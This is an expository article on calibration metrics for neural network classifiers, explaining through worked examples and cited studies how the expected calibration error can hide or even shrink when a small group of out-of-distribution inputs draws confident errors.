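# Calibration metrics and rare confident errors on out-of-distribution inputs

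## Confidence, calibration and inputs unlike the training data

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, which people use to make decisions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. These safeguards work only if the probability is low when the answer is likely to be wrong. Calibration metrics measure how far the probabilities depart from the observed rate of correct answers, usually as an average over a test set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, are the hard case for these metrics.

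A neural network classifier first computes one score per class, also called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for toad become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts cat with a confidence of 0.84, where confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and the effect is exponential, so a lead of 7 points makes one class about 1,100 times as probable as another.

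### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree at every level of confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

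A classifier is overconfident if its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. The requirement that accuracy match confidence applies only to the top class. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that this is much weaker than requiring the probabilities of all the classes to be right together.

Calibration is also a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. A single prediction at confidence 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it misses by 0.3 or 0.7, as Lane (2025) illustrates in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. A calibrated classifier can also be useless. Pavlovic (2025) gives an example in *Understanding Model Calibration* with ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A program that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time is perfectly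 calibrated on these pictures, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong.

The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram. The analyst groups predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

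The same diagram works for weather forecasts, with the frequency of rain in place of accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues plot Hallenbeck's 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, grouped into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so that point sits above the diagonal. In the bin from 20 to 29%, it rained after 7 of 31 forecasts, or 23%, so that point sits very slightly below the diagonal.

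The shape of a reliability diagram depends on where the bins fall. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different shapes. Their data covered a single rainy season, and bins with few forecasts are especially unstable.

### The expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin $B_m$, take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, then average these gaps with weights equal to the bins' shares of the $n$ predictions:

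$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins as follows.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

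The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.07. The lowest bin adds little because it holds few predictions, an effect called dilution. If all 100 predictions were in one bin, accuracy would be 0.73 and mean confidence 0.72. The ECE would then drop to 0.01 because of cancellation, in which underconfidence and overconfidence offset each other.

Meteorologists were comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes long before machine learning researchers did. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported from American forecasting programmes that human forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Later papers on classifiers commonly cite it for the reliability diagram.

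The ECE is much more recent. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) defined it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* for two-class classifiers, using ten bins and comparing the fraction of positive cases in each bin with the mean predicted probability. They also defined the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Most later authors cite the same group's 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which repeats both definitions.

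Guo and colleagues made the measure standard in deep learning. They applied it to the top class of many-class networks, which gives the formula above, and found that most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a modern 110-layer network was more accurate than a five-layer network of an older design but had a higher ECE (16.5% against 4.9%). Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

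That result prompted a lot of new work. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, with about ten new ones a year since 2017, but Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, still recommends the ECE to students as the default.

Lane also reports later findings that architecture affects calibration more than the number of parameters does, and that some recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

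### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the confidences of a finished classifier with the help of labelled data held out from training. Three methods recur throughout the literature.

Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. An optimiser picks the $T$ that makes the held-out labels most probable. For overconfident networks, $T$ is usually above 1, which makes the probabilities more even. With $T = 2$, the probability of cat in the example above drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method.

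Platt scaling is older and has two parameters. It passes a score $z$ through an S-shaped logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the held-out data. Platt devised it for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are distances from a boundary rather than probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the curve, which suits underconfident probabilities, can make overconfident ones worse.

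Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-confidence group is less accurate. It then assigns each remaining group's observed accuracy as the new confidence, so the map from old to new confidence is a rising step function.

All three methods use only the classifier's outputs, so they assign the same confidence to an unfamiliar input and a familiar one if the classifier gives both the same scores. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. Silva Filho and colleagues exclude OOD inputs from their survey.

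### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out of distribution" covers situations that differ in one important respect, namely whether the classifier has any chance of being right.

Degraded inputs are poor-quality versions of familiar things, such as photographs with blur or sensor noise, so the correct label is still one the classifier can choose. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that corrupted the test data at five levels of severity. The ECE rose for every uncertainty estimation method compared, and more steeply at higher severity. Ideally, confidence would fall along with accuracy and the ECE would stay level. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, had the smallest increase.

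New variants of known classes clearly belong to those classes but are of a kind missing from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a drawing of a dog shown to a classifier that has seen only photographs of dogs. Such inputs also have a correct answer, and high confidence in it may be justified.

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a classifier can predict. A classifier for animals and vehicles that receives a picture of a house number must still label it as an animal or a vehicle, and either label is wrong. Accuracy on such inputs is zero, so the calibration gap equals the classifier's confidence. If the classifier has $K$ classes and no option to abstain, its largest probability is at least $1/K$, so the gap is at least 0.1 for a ten-class classifier.

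Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on the house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 78% of the house numbers.

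### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large family of networks, the predicted probabilities concentrate on one class in the limit as inputs move further from the training data, rather than evening out. These networks are built from linear layers (including convolutions), average or max pooling, and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

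Such a network is piecewise affine. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the score of class $k$ is a linear function plus a constant, $f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on

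$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k.$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the logit of the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ exceeds all the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear part $v_k$ within a region, since the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. The result holds for almost every direction, with exceptions where two classes tie for the steepest slope. Temperature scaling does not change this result, because the top class's lead still grows without bound when all scores are divided by a fixed $T$.

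The theorem's most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on random noise, scaling up each noise image until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%. High confidence on meaningless images is therefore easy to produce within the valid range, at least deliberately.

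The theorem concerns confidence, not correctness, and gives no estimate of how often a deployed classifier will meet such inputs. Its proof does not directly apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine. Design changes can also prevent the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

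Overconfidence is harder to reduce on inputs that resemble the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and, near each one, on the image with the highest confidence they could find. Mean confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which look much more like the training photographs, mean confidence stayed at 0.76.

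A confident error is a wrong prediction made with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 0.99. Unfamiliar inputs can cause such errors, but these inputs may be very rare in the data a developer uses to compute the ECE. The average gap between confidence and accuracy could therefore be small even if the model makes confident errors on a few of them.

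## What happens to the binned average when errors sit in a small group

A small group of confident errors can leave the ECE almost unchanged, or even lower it. The reasons are easier to see after a small rearrangement of the formula. Let $p_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A bin's gap is the difference between two averages, and multiplying it by the bin's size turns both averages into sums:

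$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(c_i - p_i)\Bigr|$$

Torabian and Urner (2024) write each bin's gap this way in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*. The inner sum is the number of errors implied by the confidences in the bin minus the number that occurred. For example, a prediction at confidence 0.98 implies a 2% chance of error, so 6,000 such predictions imply 120 errors. The sum is positive if the bin is underconfident and negative if it is overconfident. The formula drops the sign only after summing over the whole bin.

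### Dilution

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set is OOD and the rest is ordinary, and keep the bin edges fixed. In bin $m$, let $I_m$ be the sum of $c_i - p_i$ over the ordinary inputs and $O_m$ the sum over the OOD inputs. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m |I_m + O_m| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m |I_m| + \frac{1}{n}\sum_m |O_m|.$$

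There are $(1-\varepsilon)n$ ordinary inputs and $\varepsilon n$ OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the two groups' own ECEs:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{OOD}}$$

*Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) uses the same step to prove that a population's overall calibration gap is at most the size-weighted sum of its groups' gaps. Since no ECE can exceed 1, the OOD inputs can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the total. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that this limit holds trivially for any small group.

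If one test input in 200 is OOD and the classifier gets every one of them wrong with near-certainty, the ECE rises by at most 0.005. That rise would be hard to notice next to the ECE of 0.04 to 0.10 typical of Guo and colleagues' networks. If only one input in 10,000 is OOD, the rise is at most 0.0001.

Dilution is acceptable if the user needs the average. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) point out that a wildly incorrect prediction may have little effect on the ECE. They grant that a model perhaps shouldn't be penalized heavily for a single mistake, but they consider such a mistake much more important in a model that predicts disease. Weighting by share is suitable when the test set matches the conditions of use and all errors do about the same harm. If the harm from a single error has no upper limit, the expected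 harm can be arbitrarily large even when the ECE is tiny.

### Cancellation

The inequality above gives only an upper limit. The pooled ECE can also fall below the ECE of the ordinary inputs, because errors in one group can offset underconfidence in another. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, which is the difference between the two weighted terms:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \ge \bigl|(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{ordinary}} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{OOD}}\bigr|$$

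Take a classifier with 9,950 ordinary test inputs. It answers 6,000 of them at confidence 0.98 and gets 5,910 right, so it is slightly underconfident there. It answers the other 3,950 at confidence 0.80 and gets exactly 80% right. Now add 50 OOD inputs that belong to none of its classes. The classifier answers all of them at confidence 0.99, and every answer is wrong. (The arithmetic would be the same for inputs from known classes if the classifier got them all wrong.)

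| Inputs | Number | Confidence | Implied errors | Actual errors | Implied minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high confidence | 6,000 | 0.98 | 120 | 90 | +30 |
| Ordinary, lower confidence | 3,950 | 0.80 | 790 | 790 | 0 |
| OOD | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 50 | −49.5 |

With ten bins of equal width, 0.98 and 0.99 fall into the same bin. Before the OOD inputs are added, that bin's total is +30 and the ECE is 30/9,950, or 0.0030. Afterwards, the total is 30 − 49.5 = −19.5 and the ECE is 19.5/10,000, or about 0.0020. The ECE has improved by about a third, even though the number of errors at confidence 0.98 or above has risen from 90 to 140 and accuracy has fallen from 91.2% to 90.7%.

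Slight underconfidence on ordinary inputs is enough to offset confident errors in the binned average. The classifier makes 6,000 ordinary predictions at 0.98, and their accuracy exceeds their confidence by an average of 0.005, so 198 of them offset one error at 0.99.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives an identity for the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The gap equals the wrong answers' average confidence times their share, minus the right answers' average shortfall from full confidence times their share. In the top bin of the example, the confidences of the 140 wrong answers add up to 137.7. The 5,910 right answers each fall short of full confidence by 0.02, which adds up to 118.2. The difference is again 19.5. The right answers' small shortfalls therefore offset most of the wrong answers' near-full confidence.

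### When the ECE does rise

The table below shows the simplest case, a larger OOD group. The number of ordinary inputs stays at 9,950 while the number of OOD inputs varies, and the model gets every OOD input wrong at confidence 0.99.

| OOD inputs added | Total in the top bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | 0.0030 |
| 30 | +0.3 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | −19.5 | 0.0020 |
| 61 | −30.4 | 0.0030 |
| 100 | −69 | 0.0069 |
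| 500 | −465 | 0.0445 |

With 30 such errors, the classifier looks almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE a hundredth of that on the ordinary inputs alone. The ECE doesn't return to its original value until there are 61 errors, and it rises steadily as more are added. At 500 errors, nearly 5% of the test set is OOD, and few readers would miss the increase.

The ECE also rises if the errors have a bin to themselves, since that bin has no underconfidence to offset them. Suppose the 50 OOD inputs had received confidence 0.60 instead of 0.99. They would land in an otherwise empty bin and add −30 there, while the top bin kept its +30. The ECE would be 60/10,000, or 0.0060, which is twice its original value, whereas the same errors at 0.99 lower it. The classifier that assigns 0.60 therefore gets the worse score, even though anyone who relies on high-confidence answers would much prefer it.

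In the third case, the bin is already overconfident. If the classifier had got 5,850 of the 6,000 high-confidence inputs right instead of 5,910, the top bin would start at −30 and the initial ECE would still be 0.0030. Adding the 50 OOD errors would bring the total to −79.5 and the ECE to about 0.0080, the highest value that the dilution inequality allows. Adding the same failures to two classifiers with identical ECEs on ordinary data can therefore move their ECEs in opposite directions.

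Real image classifiers differ in this way. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent networks were underconfident on the ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, for instance, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on images altered by 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, with correct labels still among the classes the networks knew. As severity increased, all the networks became less accurate, but ECE rose for the older, overconfident networks and fell for the recent ones.

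On ImageNet-V2, a test set with a milder, real-world shift, the ECE again fell for the recent networks, by 0.022 to 0.037, and rose for the older ones, by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets underconfidence.

This is the arithmetic of the worked example on a larger scale, but here the whole test set shifted, so the lower ECE correctly reflects that confidence and accuracy are closer together on the shifted images. In the worked example, confidence and accuracy do not get closer for any group. The model is as underconfident as before on the ordinary inputs, and its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.99 on the OOD inputs.

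### More bins and bins of equal size

Splitting a bin in two can never lower the ECE on a given test set, because $|a+b| \le |a|+|b|$. In the worked example, 100 bins of equal width put 0.98 and 0.99 in different bins. The surplus of 30 and the deficit of 49.5 then add up instead of cancelling, so the ECE is 79.5/10,000, or about 0.0080. The dilution remains, so a group on which the classifier is always wrong with confidence 0.99 still raises the ECE by only about 0.005.

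The guarantee holds only when the new bins subdivide the old ones. Going from 10 bins to 20 does this, but going from 10 to 15 moves the edges and can raise or lower the ECE.

Kumar, Liang and Ma proved the corresponding result for the underlying distribution in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), showing that binning never overstates the true calibration error. They also showed that for any choice of bins and any model whose score varies continuously and never repeats, there is a data distribution where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their construction, the model's probability is too low for half of each bin and too high for the other half.

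An ImageNet experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. They recalibrated a network with Platt scaling on 20,000 images, chose the bins with another 5,000 and measured the calibration error on 25,000 more. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. They used a root-mean-square version of the error for the main result and found the same pattern with the ECE.

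With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions and its gap becomes noisier. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) therefore treats the number of bins as a choice of statistical resolution. If every prediction has its own bin, the ECE becomes the average of $|c_i - p_i|$ and no longer measures calibration. In the worked example this average is 0.15, and most of it comes from the 3,950 predictions at 0.80, which are exactly calibrated.

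Another option is to give each bin the same number of predictions, which makes bins narrow where predictions are dense. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) recommends these equal-mass bins, which it calls adaptive. Neural networks are usually very confident, so with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two typically contribute most of the ECE. Nixon and colleagues also found that rankings of recalibration methods were more stable with equal-mass bins as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50.

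In the worked example, ten equal-mass bins hold 1,000 predictions each. The top bin contains the 50 OOD inputs and only 950 of the ordinary inputs at 0.98. If the right answers are spread evenly among predictions of equal confidence, those 950 have a surplus of 4.75, far too little to offset the OOD inputs' deficit of 49.5. The top bin is left with a deficit of 44.75, and the other bins have surpluses totaling 25.25. The ECE adds the sizes of these gaps and divides by the 10,000 predictions, which gives 0.0070. So with equal-mass bins, the failures more than double the ECE instead of lowering it.

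This success depends on the OOD inputs having the highest confidence in the test set. If the classifier had given them a confidence of 0.98, like the 6,000 ordinary inputs, even the narrowest equal-width bins would have put both groups in the same bin. The top bin's total would then be 30 − 49 = −19, and the ECE would be 0.0019.

Dropping the absolute values makes the cancellation worse. Sumler and colleagues discuss a signed version of the ECE, which indicates whether a model is over- or underconfident, and warn that totals from different bins can also cancel in it. The signed sum always equals overall accuracy minus overall mean confidence, regardless of how the bins are chosen. In the worked example, it is −0.00195 with ten, a hundred or a thousand bins.

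### Probability deviation error

Torabian and Urner attribute one kind of error cancellation to averaging the scores in a bin, and propose a metric that omits this step. In their example, every input in a bin has a true probability of 0.5 of being positive, but a two-class model gives half of them 0.35 and the other half 0.65. The mean score is 0.5, and with enough data the observed frequency is too, so the bin's gap is 0 even though every score is off by 0.15.

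Their probability deviation error (PDE) compares each score separately with the bin's observed frequency $\bar{y}_m$, and averages the distances:

$$\mathrm{PDE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i\in B_m}|p_i - \bar{y}_m|$$

For the bin in the example, the PDE is 0.15. With the same bins, the PDE is never lower than the ECE. On synthetic data with known probabilities, Torabian and Urner compared both metrics with the average distance between a model's scores and the true probabilities. The PDE was mostly closer to this distance than the ECE was, as long as each bin held enough samples.

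The PDE, however, can be nonzero even when the model is perfect. If the true probability in the example is instead 0.35 for the first half and 0.65 for the second, the model's predictions are exactly right, but the observed frequency in the bin is still 0.5 and the PDE is still 0.15. The metric is accurate only if the true probability hardly varies within a bin. With ten bins of equal width, 0.35 and 0.65 fall in separate bins, and the ordinary ECE is correct in both cases, at 0.15 for the original example and 0 for the modified one.

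The PDE does not help with the small group of confident errors either. In the worked example, with confidence as the score and correctness as the label, the top bin has an observed accuracy of 0.977 after the OOD inputs are added. Both scores in the bin, 0.98 and 0.99, are above that value, so the distances all have the same sign. The PDE therefore equals the ECE, and both fall from 0.0030 to 0.0020. The PDE prevents high and low scores from cancelling, but here the surplus of right answers on one group cancels the errors on another.

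### Indifference to location

Even without dilution or cancellation, the ECE cannot show which inputs the classifier gets wrong, because its formula uses only the pairs $(p_i, c_i)$. If two test inputs swap their pairs, the ECE stays the same for any bins based on confidence. So does every other metric that depends only on the collection of pairs, including the largest gap in any bin and the accuracy above a confidence threshold.

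Consider two classifiers that each answer 6,000 inputs at confidence 0.98 and make 120 errors. The first is wrong on 2% of every kind of input. The second gets all 120 snow-covered road signs wrong and everything else right. Both have an ECE of 0. If snow-covered signs rise from 2% of the test set to 10% of inputs in winter, and confidence stays at 0.98, the first classifier is still right 98% of the time, but the second drops to 90%. The test results contained enough information to predict this drop, but ECE discards the link between errors and inputs.

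*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example in which a calibrated model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy in the probabilities the grouping loss. It adds that the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, is not enough on its own to judge the probabilities, because a score of 0.15 may come from the best possible probabilities for a problem with a lot of inherent chance or from poor probabilities for a predictable one.

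Splitting the test set can reveal calibration errors that don't show up in the pooled ECE, but this depends on the choice of split. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a wrist-worn optical sensor. One recalibrated model had a pooled ECE of 0.048, but its ECE was 0.229 on recordings without fibrillation and 0.338 on recordings with it. By the dilution inequality, the pooled ECE could have been as high as 0.27, so most of the two groups' gaps cancelled.

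That comparison overstates the fault, because Bench and colleagues split the data by the true answer, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. About 62% of their test recordings were free of fibrillation. A model that always answered "no fibrillation" at confidence 0.62 would be calibrated on the full test set, but it would have a gap of 0.38 on the recordings without fibrillation and 0.62 on those with it. A fairer split would use something known before the prediction, such as the type of input.

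In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such splits automatically. In a synthetic test with 10,000 points in three clusters, they made the model overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large gaps. They then trained a second network to find regions of over- or underconfidence in the answers of 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06.

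In those 18 cases, however, the worse region was large, holding 41% of the test examples on average. The method also penalises isolated neighbourhoods, since estimates from a few examples are noisy. The results are good evidence that opposite errors cancel between common kinds of input, but the method is poorly suited to finding 50 bad inputs among 10,000.

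## The view that average calibration suffices if shifted data are scored separately

Dilution and cancellation arise because ordinary and OOD inputs share one average. A developer who knows which test inputs are OOD can avoid both by computing a separate ECE for them. In the worked example with 50 OOD inputs among 10,000, the pooled ECE is 0.0020, but the ordinary inputs alone have an ECE of 0.0030 and the OOD inputs alone have an ECE of 0.99. On this view, the ECE is a sound metric and the mistake is pooling the two groups.

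Separate scores also let users put in their own conditions. If split $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the inputs a classifier will meet, the dilution inequality extends to any number of splits:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{in use}} \le \sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{ECE}_s$$

If shifted data are scored separately, a hospital that expects 5% of its scans to come from a new machine can give the score for those scans a 5% weight in its average, whatever their share of the developer's test set.

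There are good reasons to keep the ECE itself. It is in units of probability, and so many papers report it that comparisons are easy. Readers can also see it in a reliability diagram, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, think partly explains its popularity. The ECE gives a guarantee about decisions too. Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, and loses $\tau$ for a needless action and $1-\tau$ for a missed one. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that no other rule based on the same probability could reduce the average loss by more than the exact, unbinned ECE. The exact ECE of a shifted split gives the same guarantee for that split.

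Ovadia and colleagues scored shifted data separately in their 2019 corruption experiment, computing an ECE for each severity. They also found that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*. Minderer and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), where large pretrained models were better calibrated and more robust to shift. But they found that accuracy and calibration were correlated mainly among high-performing models, and that the pattern did not carry over from one dataset to another. Developers therefore have to measure calibration under shift rather than infer it from accuracy.

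### Unseen subtypes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, applied separate scoring to new variants of known classes. Their toy example is a classifier that learns "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats. They then test it on a ship and a deer. Both belong to classes it has learned, but it labels the deer a vehicle, with the same confidence as for the ship.

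In the experiments, each broad class had some subtypes in the training data and others that appeared only in the test data. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller sets drawn from ImageNet, with two seen and two unseen subtypes per class. In iNaturalist, the classes are 25 biological orders, and the unseen subtypes are 3,427 species. Su and colleagues trained networks of five designs from scratch, ranging from the 2012 AlexNet to the more recent ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. They also used CIFAR-100 as a check, but trained only the two smallest designs on it.

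The table gives their results for one of the five, ResNet-50, in percentage points. Each cell lists the value for seen subtypes, then the value for unseen subtypes.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 / 21.7 | 1.4 / 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 / 56.8 | 93.4 / 84.4 | 4.5 / 27.6 | 2.2 / 19.6 |
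| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 / 45.3 | 88.1 / 71.8 | 4.4 / 26.5 | 1.6 / 18.7 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 / 63.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 10.3 / 19.3 | 1.4 / 8.3 |

On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by only 11. The other networks showed the same pattern. Across all 22 pairs of network and dataset, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points and confidence by 2 to 16, and the ECE rose by 5 to 28 points.

Any loss of accuracy might have this effect, so Su and colleagues compared unseen subtypes with corrupted images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of seen subtypes. For each kind, they worked out the severity that would lower accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, and left out the kinds they could not match. For ResNet-50, averaged over the four datasets in the table, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but by only 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. A good ECE on blurred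 or noisy photographs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unseen subtypes.

Training from scratch accounts for part of this contrast. When Su and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine classes, confidence fell 52% as much as accuracy on unseen subtypes and 56% as much under corruption, compared with 37% and 76% when training from scratch. The two kinds of shift became nearly alike partly because the pretrained network's confidence fell less, relative to accuracy, under corruption. The difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points but remained large. Developers often start from pretrained networks, so the 12.8-point difference may be the better guide to practice.

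### Recalibration and detection

Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out images of seen subtypes, nearly eliminated calibration error on those subtypes. On unseen subtypes, it lowered ResNet-50's ECE by 18 to 57%, depending on the dataset. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, did slightly better on unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25, with an ECE of 16.6 points, but worse on the other three datasets. On Living-17, its ECE on unseen subtypes was 25.3, compared with 19.6 for temperature scaling.

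Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the unseen subtypes, using their labels. This temperature was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the seen subtypes, and it reduced the unseen ECE to between 2 and 5 points. A single temperature could therefore correct most of the average overconfidence on unseen subtypes. But the higher temperature made the network underconfident on seen subtypes and raised their ECE to about 10 points. A developer would have to apply it only to unseen subtypes, and so would need to know which inputs those are.

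Standard scores for detecting OOD inputs were not much help in detecting images of unseen subtypes. They were measured by the chance that a random image of an unseen subtype gets a higher novelty score than a random image of a seen one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ImageNet-25, low confidence scored 0.72 and the energy score, which combines all the logits, scored 0.71. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class centre, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of seen-subtype images flagged only 6 to 16% of unseen-subtype images, depending on the dataset. Pretraining helped here too, raising the Mahalanobis result to 0.75.

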